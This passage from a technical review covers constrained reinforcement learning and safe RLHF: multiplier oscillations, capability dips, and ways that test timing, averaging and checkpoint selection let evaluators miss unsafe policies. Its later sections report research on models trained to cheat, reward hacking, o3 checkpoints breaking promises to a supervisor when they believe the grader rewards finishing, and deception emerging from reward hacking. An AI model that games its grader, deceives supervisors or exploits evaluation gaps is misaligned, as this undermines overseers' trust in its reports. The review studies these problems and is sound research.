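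The same applies to a third objective, which trains the model to imitate answers from its earlier fine-tuning dataset. The objective's weight was 8 in the first round, then 2 and 1, and the algorithm does not divide it by 1 + λ. This objective could slow the learning of new skills while λ is high. It could also make dips shallower, because the model keeps seeing good answers even after it stops producing them. The experiments did not separate these effects.

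### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that often gave harmful answers. In each round, they collected new human judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they also tested the latest model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added the successful ones to the training prompts.

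On the evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The final model's Elo rating, a score computed from people's pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. The first two rounds mainly lowered the cost, while the third mainly raised the reward and kept most answers harmless.

This order is weak evidence of a dip in helpfulness, although it resembles a period of caution followed by recovery. Between rounds, the researchers changed the prompts, the scoring models and the cost limit, and they used the previous round's final model as the new reference policy. Any of these changes could have affected helpfulness.

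The curves from within the first round would be more informative if they included the reward. They cover about 300 steps and show λ and the moving average of the cost, with λ decreasing once the model met its constraint, but they can't show whether helpfulness fell while λ was high. The final results don't settle this either. For every method, the researchers compared checkpoints from the same run and chose one that was well trained but did not yet exploit the reward model. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it can miss a temporary drop in helpfulness.

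Training also produced answers that were only partly safe. In some successful attacks, the model refused a request and then gave harmful information anyway. For example, the first-round model declined to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed suitable ones. Dai and colleagues describe such answers as an intermediate state in a model that is becoming both more helpful and more harmless. They did not record the multiplier λ alongside these examples, so there is no evidence that changes in λ caused them.

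#### Learned and fixed weights

To test whether the moving multiplier was necessary, Dai and colleagues also trained models on R − νC with seven fixed values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Values of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and values of 5 or more did the opposite. Values of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the learned multiplier did.

To compare learned and fixed weights, GPT-4 chose between each model's answers and those of Alpaca-7B, according to the 2023 preprint of *Safe RLHF*. The test shows that a learned weight can beat a coarse search over fixed ones, but not why. The best fixed weight may lie between the values tested, or a changing weight may lead training through better intermediate policies, as Spoor and colleagues suggested for robot tasks.

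### Keeping reward models within their useful range

Moskovitz and colleagues instead used constraints to prevent over-optimisation, with multipliers that limited the rewards themselves. They call the score at which quality starts to fall a "proxy point".

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The first of two rewards, METEOR, measured how closely the model's words and phrasing matched the line a person had written. The second measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers averaged six other measures of wording and variety as a stand-in for true quality. They chose these six because this average fell when training pushed either reward too far, not to represent human preferences.

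The two rewards were correlated, so the proxy point for each depended on the other. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to the results of ten training runs and looked for its highest point. This gave targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. They then tried three kinds of constraint:

| Version | What it maximises | Constraint on the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality | closeness to the original model | at least the target |
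| Equality | closeness to the original model | exactly the target |
| Upper limit | both rewards | at most the target |

In the first two versions, the model initially learns to reach its targets. As it does, the multipliers fall, and the training objective gives more weight to returning towards the original model. In the equality version, a multiplier can become negative, so that training lowers a reward that is above its target. The inequality version lets a reward keep rising past its target, as happened with the intent score.

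Both versions achieved higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had used ten runs to choose those weights. The equality version was slightly better at the end. It also remained more stable than ordinary PPO when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% lower made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner. Setting them 10% higher raised the rewards beyond their useful range at the expense of the KL objective.

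The upper-limit version did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. In one example run, both multipliers and both rewards oscillated strongly throughout training, which is some of the most direct evidence of constraint-driven swings in a language model. The researchers say that targets in the middle of a reward's range make the oscillations worse. The caption labels the run as the upper-limit version, but the plot's axes use a function that the paper otherwise reserves for the equality version.

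The run shows that the scores used in training can swing together with their multipliers. The plot omits the separate measure of quality, so it doesn't show whether the text got worse each time a score fell.

#### The same score with different quality

A later experiment shows why that separate measure matters. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran the constrained method as a baseline with Alpaca-7B in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained the language model on scores from smaller reward models that imitated an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which they used as the standard of true quality. The constraint kept the smaller model's score near its target, but the larger model's score continued to change.

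Their other measurements suggest a reason. The smaller reward model predicted the larger one's preference 75.9% of the time when an answer contained only words that were plausible given the reward model's training data. Accuracy fell to 58.1% when an answer contained an implausible word, and such answers became more common as training progressed. The language model's score could therefore stay the same while it moved towards answers that the smaller reward model judged inaccurately. The constrained score can hold steady when quality changes, or swing when quality barely changes.

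Dai, Chen and colleagues also attribute this baseline's instability to the Lagrangian method. This is a plausible interpretation, but confirming it would require comparing different multiplier updates.

### How bounded multipliers get stuck

Moskovitz and colleagues passed each multiplier through a function that flattens out at both ends, to prevent very large penalties. The inequality version used the sigmoid, which keeps the weight between 0 and 1, and the equality version used the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps it between −1 and 1. In the inequality version with two constraints, the KL objective's weight was 2 minus the sum of the two constraint weights, so the objective disappeared when both constraint weights reached 1.

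The flat ends of the bounding function can delay recovery. The algorithm adjusts an underlying number ξ, and the gradient for ξ is the constraint error times the slope of the bounding function. For tanh, the slope falls from 1 at ξ = 0 to about 0.01 at ξ = 3, where the weight is 0.995, so the same error moves ξ about a hundred times more slowly.

With a constant error and small steps, the weight takes about 37 times as long to fall to zero from 0.995 as from 0.76. A long violation can therefore leave the weight stuck near its maximum after the constraint is satisfied. This is a form of windup, and it could prolong a dip even if the policy responds immediately. It may also have helped make the multipliers "sticky" in the work of Moskovitz and colleagues, who reduced the problem by lowering momentum.

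The algorithm could avoid the problem by storing the weight itself and clipping it to between −1 and 1. The weight would then start to fall at full speed as soon as the error changed sign. As with any capped multiplier, this works only if the clipping applies to the stored value.

### Optimistic updates for a language model

Li and colleagues try to remove the swings with optimistic updates for both the policy and the multiplier. If the policy can be any set of probabilities over answers, they prove that the final policy and multiplier converge to the solution, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor at each update. The proof makes three main assumptions:

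1. Some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare.
2. All rewards have a finite maximum size.
3. The reference policy gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability p_min.

For a neural network, the proof also assumes that small changes in parameters cause only small changes in log-probabilities. It then guarantees that training gets within a certain distance of the solution, which depends on estimation errors and on p_min. For a language model, p_min can be extremely small. A 100-token answer in which each token has a probability of 10% has a total probability of 10^(−100), so the guaranteed distance could be too large to be useful.

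#### A two-answer example

In an example that illustrates the method, a policy chooses between two answers. The first earns a helpfulness reward of 1 and the second earns 0, but the policy may give the first answer at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives it 30% of the time, so it is the best permitted policy, and a multiplier of 1 keeps the trained policy there. With a KL coefficient of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the standard method kept oscillating, while the optimistic method converged.

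The example also shows how much depends on details of the standard method. Near the solution, a simultaneous update multiplies the squared size of the swings by

1 − 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 1.05,

so they grow. With alternating updates, the last term would disappear and the factor would be 0.97, so the swings would shrink. Simultaneous updates would also settle if the multiplier's step size were below about 0.24. An optimistic update is therefore one remedy among several, and the alternatives are simpler.

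#### The test on Alpaca-7B

For their language-model experiment, Li and colleagues reused Alpaca-7B and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, with about 27,000 training prompts. They trained the policy with ordinary PPO and made only the multiplier's update optimistic, using the same one-gradient rule as *ReLOAD*. For example, when the gradient for ln λ falls from 2 to 0.5, the rule gives −1 and lowers λ while the gradient is still positive. This adds almost no computation. The full method needs more computation because it maintains a predicted policy alongside the actual one and has to measure how well the prediction satisfies the constraint.

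The optimistic version met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the standard version ended up less safe. When the researchers scored the models' answers after training, the optimistic version did better on both helpfulness and safety.

Li and colleagues chose settings that would make the standard method unstable, which favoured this result. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's step size of 0.5 was 12.5 to 50 times as large. This is a reasonable stress test, but it leaves open whether the optimistic update helps at normal settings. The scores came from the models used in training, so they are not an independent measure of quality. The experiment also does not test the convergence theorem directly, because the theorem requires predictions for the policy as well.

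### Fixing the penalty before training

If a changing multiplier causes the swings, another option is to keep it fixed. Li and colleagues describe "one-shot" methods, which calculate λ before training the policy. Researchers can use the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to estimate the cost at any λ from answers the reference policy has already generated. They search for the λ that meets the limit, then train once with that value.

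Calculating λ before training and keeping it fixed removes any dip caused by a changing λ. However, the calculation assumes the network will reach the policy in the formula. If training falls short, the chosen λ can be too high or too low, and nothing corrects the error.

#### A penalty that acts only during violations

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep λ fixed but apply it only while the average cost exceeds its limit. Their policy maximises

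J − λ max(0, J_C − d),

where J_C is now the average cost itself and d its limit. Below the limit, the penalty has no effect on the gradient. Above it, the penalty acts at full strength, so there is no accumulated value to wind up or unwind.

The difficulty is choosing λ. The paper's theorem assumes that no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, and it states that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if

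λ ≥ R_max/ε.

A policy that violates the limit can be optimal only if its extra reward is at least as large as its penalty, so the violation is at most the extra reward divided by λ. If rewards can be negative as well as positive, the extra reward can be as large as 2R_max, and a safe λ is then twice the value in the theorem. With rewards between −10 and 10 and a permitted violation of 0.1, a safe λ would be 200.

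Such a large penalty is usually unnecessary. As the discussion of regret explained, a policy can gain at most λ* times its excess cost by violating the limit, where λ* is the correct multiplier. Any fixed penalty above λ* therefore outweighs this gain, so the best policy stays within the limit. Pandit and colleagues report that a moderate λ is enough to maintain a high level of safety in practice. However, λ* is unknown before training.

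Setting λ too high has a cost that the theorem does not cover, because the theorem describes the best policy and not the route to it. In the earlier worked example, the correct multiplier is 1 and the best permitted score is −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, a fixed penalty has these long-run effects:

| Fixed λ | Range of x (limit: 1) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 1.5 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.95 to 1.05 | −0.55 |
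| 20 | about −0.9 to 1.1 | about −4 |

The weakest penalty leaves a permanent violation. At λ = 2, the policy stays close to its limit with hardly any dip in score. At λ = 20, every small violation triggers a huge correction, and the policy needs about ten steps to recover before the cycle repeats. Cutting the step size to 0.01 would raise the lowest score to about −0.7 but also slow learning. A penalty with a fixed λ can therefore cause repeated losses of capability, because it still switches on and off.

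Noisy cost estimates add to the switching. When the true average cost is near the limit, random errors in each batch determine whether the penalty applies. A learned multiplier responds more gradually to these errors.

#### A different cost model

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model. They argue that rankings can outweigh safety labels because five answers to a prompt provide five labels but ten pairwise comparisons. A safe answer can receive a positive cost because it lost several comparisons with even safer ones. They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model was sensitive to individual words. It gave an unsafe rating to a refusal that called an attempt to obtain government secrets "dangerous and unethical". Their replacement, a classifier trained only on safe/unsafe labels, matched human safety judgements about 92% of the time.

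Errors in the cost model can contribute to temporary capability loss as well as affect safety. If the cost model penalises harmless answers, the measured cost stays above its limit and a learned multiplier keeps rising, even though the answers are already safe. The policy then loses helpfulness with no gain in safety. Better damping of the multiplier would not help, because the controller would still be holding the wrong quantity at its limit.

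Human evaluators preferred the new method's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The method changed both the cost model and the penalty, so this result does not show how much the fixed penalty contributed. The "certifiable" guarantee covers only the average cost of the best possible policy, so a trained network may not meet it.

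## How a dip or a swing can mislead evaluators

Only tests can show whether a trained network meets its cost limit, and swings in cost and return during training make the results harder to interpret. Evaluators can test at the wrong times, hide the swings by averaging, pick a checkpoint that passed by luck, or mistake a suppressed ability for a missing one. Researchers have documented each kind of problem, but mostly in training without a growing multiplier.

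### Tests at the wrong times

As a constructed example, suppose the policy at training step k has a cost of

25 + 10 sin(2πk/200).

The cost swings between 15 and 35 every 200 steps, around a limit of 25. An evaluator first tests at step 150, when the cost is lowest, and then every 200 steps, so each reading is 15 although half of the policies exceed the limit.

Other regular schedules can mislead too. Tests every 100 steps from step 0 always give exactly 25, as if the policy were steady at its limit. Tests every 210 steps eventually catch the peaks, but the readings show a false, slow wave that repeats every 4,200 steps. Random timing avoids both problems. Each test has a 50% chance of finding a violation, so ten tests would all miss only about once in 1,000 tries.

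Real swings are less regular, so tests are unlikely to keep landing on the low points by accident. They could if the test schedule depended on the cost, for example if an engineer saved and tested checkpoints only when the training cost looked acceptable.

The stability gap is the clearest real case of badly timed testing, although its cause is a new task rather than a multiplier. End-of-task scores had missed it, so De Lange and colleagues proposed measures of worst-case performance.

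A good result can also stop holding as training continues. *SB-TRPO* (2025) found that in a simulated driving task, policies with almost no cost sometimes temporarily resumed violating the constraint. The paper attributes this to limited samples, approximations and rare cost signals. Missed violations matter most if the intermediate policies act in the real world, as when a robot trains outside a simulator, or if someone deploys an untested checkpoint.

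### Averages over time, runs and episodes

Smoothing a curve over time can remove a swing. In the constructed example, a 100-step moving average shrinks the swing from 10 units either side of the limit to 6.4, and a 200-step average gives a flat line at 25. Stooke and colleagues plotted their penalty weight both raw and smoothed, and only the raw values showed it jumping between extremes.

Averaging over runs has a similar effect when the runs swing out of phase. If each run swings by 10 units with random timing, the average of six runs typically swings by about 4 units, and the average of ten by about 3. Spoor and colleagues smoothed their curves and averaged them over six or ten runs, so individual runs probably swung more than the plots show.

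An average over several runs can show damping when no individual run is damped. Runs that start with the same multiplier may begin in phase and then drift out of phase. If their frequencies differ by a standard deviation of 5%, the average of many runs swings by only 2.9 units after five cycles, although every run still swings by 10.

Averaging over runs has concealed swings in real constrained training, as with the simulated walker in *ReLOAD*. But some swings survive averaging. *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) found large oscillations in the average accuracy of 200 runs and inferred from them that many runs were swinging in phase.

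Averaging can also make training look less stable than it is. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) plots every run separately because each run was steady but settled at a different point. An average with error bars would have exaggerated the variability.

Error bars can leave out the worst runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. In one task, 30% of the runs failed, and all of them lay outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean. In a hypothetical case where 30% of runs earn 0 and 70% earn 800, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367. The band from 193 to 927 excludes every failed run, and no run is near the mean.

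#### A safe average with an unsafe final policy

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) reports differences between the average cost late in training and the cost of the final policies. In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 1.5, cost averaged 0.27 over the last five checkpoints of three runs. The final policies were among those checkpoints, but their cost averaged 2.17 in a longer test. In two other settings, the late average was above the limit and the final policies were below it. The paper warns that an average over checkpoints can't establish that any single policy is safe.

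Each run's result can be worked out from the published figures. Costs in this task come in multiples of 10, and the longer test used 40 episodes per run, so each run's average must be a multiple of 0.25. The only combination that fits the reported mean and the standard deviation of 3.32 is an average cost of 6.0 in one run and 0.25 in the other two. Two final policies were therefore well within the limit, while the third exceeded it fourfold.

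By the same arithmetic, the third policy's average cost was at most 2.0 in the earlier test, which used ten episodes per checkpoint. The policy was identical in both tests, so the short test must have missed much of its cost. A single episode spent almost entirely inside a hazard could account for the difference. Averaging and short tests failed here, but that doesn't show that the policies were swinging.

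#### Rare, costly episodes

Even a single policy's average cost can be misleading. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a limit of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes average 100. A test of ten random episodes has a 35% chance of missing all the costly ones.

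Tetteh and Fleming then tested policies from five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. The worst tenth of episodes had average costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. But most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so an ordinary test would have caught them. The exception was the CPO algorithm on the PointGoal1 task, where the average cost was 19 but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms, so a policy can be dangerous even when it performs its task badly.

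### Choosing a checkpoint

Spoor and colleagues reasonably suggest deploying the best policy saved during training, since an adaptive multiplier may reach higher peaks than a fixed one. A saved checkpoint no longer changes, so later swings can't make it unsafe. In the sine-wave example, half of the checkpoints are within the limit, and accurate tests would find them.

With noisy tests, the search can succeed even when there is nothing to find. Suppose an engineer tests 20 checkpoints that all have a true cost of 27, and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2. Any one checkpoint has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit of 25. The chance that at least one does is

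1 − 0.841²⁰ ≈ 97%.

The lowest of the 20 readings averages 23.3, so the chosen checkpoint may even seem to have a safety margin.

If the engineer tested every checkpoint from the same starting states, the errors would be less independent. If the errors were identical, the chance of a false pass would drop to 16%, but any false pass would include all 20 checkpoints.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest return among those that pass, as Spoor and colleagues do, could make the problem worse. Return rises with cost in their tasks, so this rule tends to favour policies whose true cost is high but whose measured cost happens to be too low.

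#### Fresh tests after selection

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem, called maximisation bias, when researchers choose the best of many training settings. A common remedy is to choose the setting using one set of results, then collect new results and report only those.

For a checkpoint, the second stage means testing the chosen policy on new episodes. In the example, the chosen checkpoint would fail a new test as accurate as the first 84% of the time. With four times as many episodes, the random error would halve and the checkpoint would fail 98% of the time.

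The fresh test loses much of its value if the engineer repeats the search after a failure. If every checkpoint that passed the first test gets a second test of the same accuracy, the chance that at least one passes both is about 40%. With the larger second test, that chance is about 7%.

#### Evidence from unconstrained training

Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well common selection rules work when performance fluctuates. They trained PPO with 30 random seeds on each of seven control tasks and compared three rules:

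1. Take the last policy.
2. Take the policy with the best average return over the 50 most recent training episodes.
3. Test policies periodically on five separate episodes and take the best.

To judge the choices, the study estimated each policy's true return from 500 other starting states. It also measured how far the latest policy had fallen from the best so far, on a scale where 0 means no fall and 1 means a fall to the run's average or below. The table shows how often separate testing chose the better policy when two rules disagreed.

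| Size of the fall | Better than the last policy | Better than the choice from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% |
| Above 0.75 | 100% | 92% |

Separate testing is most useful when performance has dropped, as in a dip. Training data was less reliable, partly because the recent episodes came from several policies and partly because it can overstate an updated policy's performance. These experiments had no cost limit, so they support separate testing in general but don't measure how many unsafe policies would go undetected.

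*For SALE* (2023) uses a stricter rule that compares checkpoints by their worst episode instead of their average. It can also stop testing a policy as soon as one episode falls below the current best checkpoint's minimum. A safety equivalent would compare checkpoints by their highest episode cost, although a few episodes can still miss a rare failure.

*Credit Where It Matters* (2026) trains language-model agents that work in a computer's command line, picks the checkpoint with the best success rate on validation tasks, and scores it on separate benchmarks. If a run gets worse late in training, this procedure can select an earlier checkpoint. The final score then doesn't reflect the decline, so the paper examines the training curves separately.

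### Low scores and suppressed abilities

An evaluator who tests a model during a dip may conclude that it can't do something dangerous, when the penalty may only have made the model less likely to show the ability. In the earlier example with the KL penalty, the model still answers correctly 11% of the time after β doubles, so ten samples include at least one correct answer 69% of the time.

A suppressed ability can return quickly during fine-tuning. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a language model that had been trained to forget hazardous biology knowledge. Its accuracy on a test of that knowledge had dropped from 64.8% to 38.9%. Another 25 steps of training on 100 examples raised it to 61.0%, recovering about 85% of the loss. The paper's own forgetting method resisted retraining better, but accuracy still reached 58.4% after 100 steps.

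*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless sentences about other people or things could restore forgotten content if the sentences were structured similarly to it. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that training a model to forget often adds shallow mechanisms that block particular responses in particular contexts. In support, they built several blocking mechanisms in stages, which made the forgotten material harder to recover.

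#### When suppression becomes loss

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked how a suppressed ability is eventually lost. They trained small networks on an artificial language, then continued training on texts that used only half of its grammar rules. The networks soon stopped using the other rules in their output but could still interpret them in a text. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

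The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate, η. The number of steps was proportional to 1/η for suppression and 1/η² for the loss of understanding. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the steps needed for suppression and quadruple those needed for the loss of understanding. The researchers explain that a consistent gradient drives the suppression, while random errors in the updates slowly erode the understanding.

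In another experiment, a model was trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but until about step 100 it recovered French immediately when French texts returned to its training data. After that, relearning became much slower. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when models relearned forgotten skills through dialogue. Models that had forgotten more improved later and less steadily.

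Fast relearning alone doesn't prove an ability was still there, because the task may be easy. Luo and colleagues checked this by training new networks from scratch. The fine-tuned networks relearned the higher-level rules faster than new networks learned them, at least before their understanding had faded. But new networks learned the simplest rules in very few steps, faster than the fine-tuned ones relearned them. This comparison used only one random seed.

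These experiments used supervised fine-tuning or methods designed to make a model forget. None of them studied a dip caused by a changing penalty multiplier in reinforcement learning. During a short dip, an ability seems more likely to be suppressed than erased, but this is an inference. An evaluator could test it by briefly fine-tuning both the checkpoint from the bottom of a dip and a similar model that never had the ability, then comparing their progress.

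### What to record and when to test

A useful log contains the unsmoothed values of the return, the cost and its limit, and the multiplier λ or KL coefficient β at every update. The training algorithm already computes most of these numbers, so recording them takes little extra work. Recording them only at test times isn't enough. In the sine-wave example, λ is at the same point in its cycle at every test, 200 steps apart, so it looks constant too. For a language model, the log should also include the KL divergence and regular scores from a quality measure that wasn't used in training.

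Evaluators also need to see individual runs. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance, so that readers can follow real runs instead of an average. They rank runs by average return over the whole of training, which could place a run with a deep but short dip near the middle. Ranking runs by their highest cost or largest drop in return would be better for finding swings. Evaluators should likewise report the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes alongside the overall average.

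The best times to test depend on how fast λ moves. If λ changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up, the worst constraint violation occurs when λ is lowest and the deepest dip in return occurs when λ is highest, so tests at those two points will catch both.

With a fast multiplier under integral control, tests at the extremes of λ can miss both the violation and the dip. In the original worked example, λ peaks just as the policy returns to its limit. A test at that moment gives a score of −0.50, the same as the final score, and shows no sign of the earlier violation or the coming dip. The violation is largest when λ is rising fastest, and the dip is deepest when λ is falling fastest, so an evaluator should test at those two points as well as at the extremes.

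A program could start these tests automatically. Echevarrieta and colleagues propose triggering extra evaluations when training data suggests performance is getting worse, but note that researchers still need to find reliable warning signs. In constrained training, a sharp change in λ is an obvious candidate, but a few tests at random times would still be necessary to catch problems that λ doesn't reflect.

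## Whether changing pressure creates unsafe policies

Badly timed tests can miss an unsafe policy, and changing constraint pressure might also create one. An adaptive multiplier usually starts low, so a policy could learn to violate its limit before the penalty builds up. Violations could return when the multiplier falls after a cautious phase. Behaviour learned under a weak penalty could also survive later correction, even if tests no longer detect it.

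### Reward first, correction later

Spoor and colleagues compared the basic multiplier update with a multiplier fixed at its best value and found an early unsafe phase under the basic update. Policies trained with the basic update increased reward first and reduced their cost later, whereas with the fixed multiplier, return rose gradually and the policies were more conservative about cost. The multiplier λ started at 0.001 in the basic-update runs, so the earliest policies trained almost as if they had no cost limit.

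Starting the multiplier too low is only part of the reason the policy crosses its limit. In the worked example with the limit x ≤ 1, the correct multiplier is 1. If λ stays fixed at 1, a policy that starts at x = 0 approaches the limit without crossing it. With an adaptive multiplier that starts at zero and has α = 4, x climbs to 1.36. Starting that multiplier at 1 gives the same peak, because λ falls while the policy is within its limit and reaches zero before x reaches 1. A slower multiplier falls less before x reaches the limit, so its starting value matters more. With α = 0.25, starting at 1 instead of zero lowers the peak from 1.74 to 1.14.

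An engineer who knew the correct value could avoid the early violation by holding λ there until the cost first reaches its limit.

The experiments show the direction of this effect more clearly than its size, because the curves are smoothed averages and the violation percentages leave out the early phase. A fixed multiplier doesn't guarantee safe intermediate policies either, since an untrained robot can hit obstacles by accident.

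Safety training for language models often starts with a model that is already unsafe. The model that Dai and colleagues trained in *Safe RLHF* gave many harmful answers before the multiplier had any effect, so a low multiplier could have prolonged the violation but did not cause it.

### Violations that return

Under the basic update, if the multiplier λ falls and later rises again, the measured cost has gone back over its limit. Spoor and colleagues report notable oscillations in λ, so violations returned in their runs after periods of compliance.

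In two of the four tasks, policies spent almost half of the remaining training steps over the limit after first reaching it. A policy whose true cost is exactly at the limit would also exceed it in about half of all noisy measurements, so the percentage doesn't show whether the violations were tiny or large.

Stooke and colleagues' individual robot runs are better evidence, because a proportional term damped the oscillations in both cost and return. This matches the rebound in the worked example. In *ReLOAD*, a robot alternated between walking and lying down, which is a more extreme case.

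A new violation may have causes other than a falling multiplier. The policy may have discovered a faster but riskier way to earn reward, or a noisy update may have pushed it over the limit. To test whether the multiplier is responsible, a researcher could take a checkpoint from a cautious phase and continue training twice, once with the adaptive multiplier and once with λ held at its value from the checkpoint. If only the adaptive run went back over the limit, the falling multiplier would be the likely cause.

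There is much less evidence for language models. Moskovitz and colleagues recorded a run in which multipliers and scores oscillated together, but their constraints limited the rewards, not harmful answers. *Safe RLHF* reports no return of harmful behaviour after λ fell, and most answers stayed harmless in the final round.

### Behaviour that survives correction

A policy that meets its limit again may still differ from one that never violated it. The closest experiments install an unwanted behaviour on purpose, train it away and then test how easily it comes back.

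He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two language models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Most of the 2,000 training examples contained a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher had confirmed it, and the example answer followed the hint. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour in several ways:

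- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on 1,000 questions with misleading hints and correct answers.
- Gradient ascent trained the model away from the cheating answers.
- GRPO sampled four answers to each question and rewarded the correct ones.
- PEARL, the researchers' own method, also cut cheating answers off at random points and rewarded the model for recovering from there.

In the table, "cheating" is the share of questions the model got right without a hint but answered with the suggested wrong option when given the hint. "Accuracy" is the share of questions with a misleading hint that the model answered correctly.

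| Model state | GPT-OSS-20B, cheating | GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, cheating | Qwen3-4B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

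Supervised fine-tuning looked almost as successful as PEARL at this stage. The researchers then trained the models further, either on the original cheating examples or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Cheating was often easy to reactivate after supervised fine-tuning. PEARL resisted reactivation best in most settings, though the effect of supervised fine-tuning lasted longer for Qwen3-4B when there were many new cheating examples.

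The researchers' explanation is that ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model may still continue an unsafe answer once it has started one. PEARL gives the model practice at recovering from these unsafe starts.

GRPO's failure with Qwen3-4B suggests another way early behaviour could persist. If all four answers to a question follow the hint, they earn the same reward, so GRPO has no difference to learn from. A larger multiplier wouldn't help, because it would lower all four rewards equally. When the model had some supervised fine-tuning before GRPO, cheating fell to 1.3%.

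Shortening the exposure may not help much either. *Correct, Don't Delete (2026)* describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The model scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Leaving out 151 of the demonstrations barely changed the score. Replacing them with honest answers to the same tasks lowered it by 21 points, but it was still about twice the original model's score.

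These results fit the view, reported in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. The same review describes models trained on data filtered to exclude dangerous material, which resisted 10,000 steps of training on text about biological threats. Preventing a behaviour from the start may therefore be more reliable than correcting it, although that result concerns knowledge, not habits learned during reinforcement learning.

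None of these experiments used a multiplier that changed during training. The researchers taught the behaviour through many direct examples, which probably instils it more firmly than a brief period of weak pressure would. Retraining on the original cheating examples can teach the behaviour again, so if it returns after unrelated training instead, that is better evidence that it had survived.

A direct test would compare two runs that end with the same cost and return. One would start with the multiplier λ near zero and violate its limit early, while the other would keep λ fixed at a value high enough to avoid the early violation. If both were then trained further without a penalty and violations returned faster in the first run, the early phase would have had a lasting effect.

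### How language models change within a run

Intermediate versions of a language model, called checkpoints, can behave very differently from each other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that included no safety training. It examined how far each checkpoint's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward.

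They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of broken promises:

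| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. Four checkpoints showed a similar trend in harmless choices of programming style. Averaged over 14 evaluations, their sensitivity to the grader grew during training, while sensitivity to other authorities changed little. The trend was weaker and less certain in some evaluations.

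A varying safety penalty can't explain this change, since the run had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues think reinforcement learning itself was the main cause, because pursuing the grader's preferences earns high rewards across many tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes how the company tested the models, reports that signs of a model being aware of a grader became more common during training. Anthropic found these signs using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Most of them reflected a passive expectation of being graded, and the measured effects on behaviour were mainly superficial. The measurements came from a somewhat different version of the model, so the released one may have developed differently.

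Learning to exploit a reward can also change behaviour elsewhere. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), deception about tool use increased in a run where the model o3-mini learned to cheat on programming tests, but decreased in a comparison run. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose when reward hacking began, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack.

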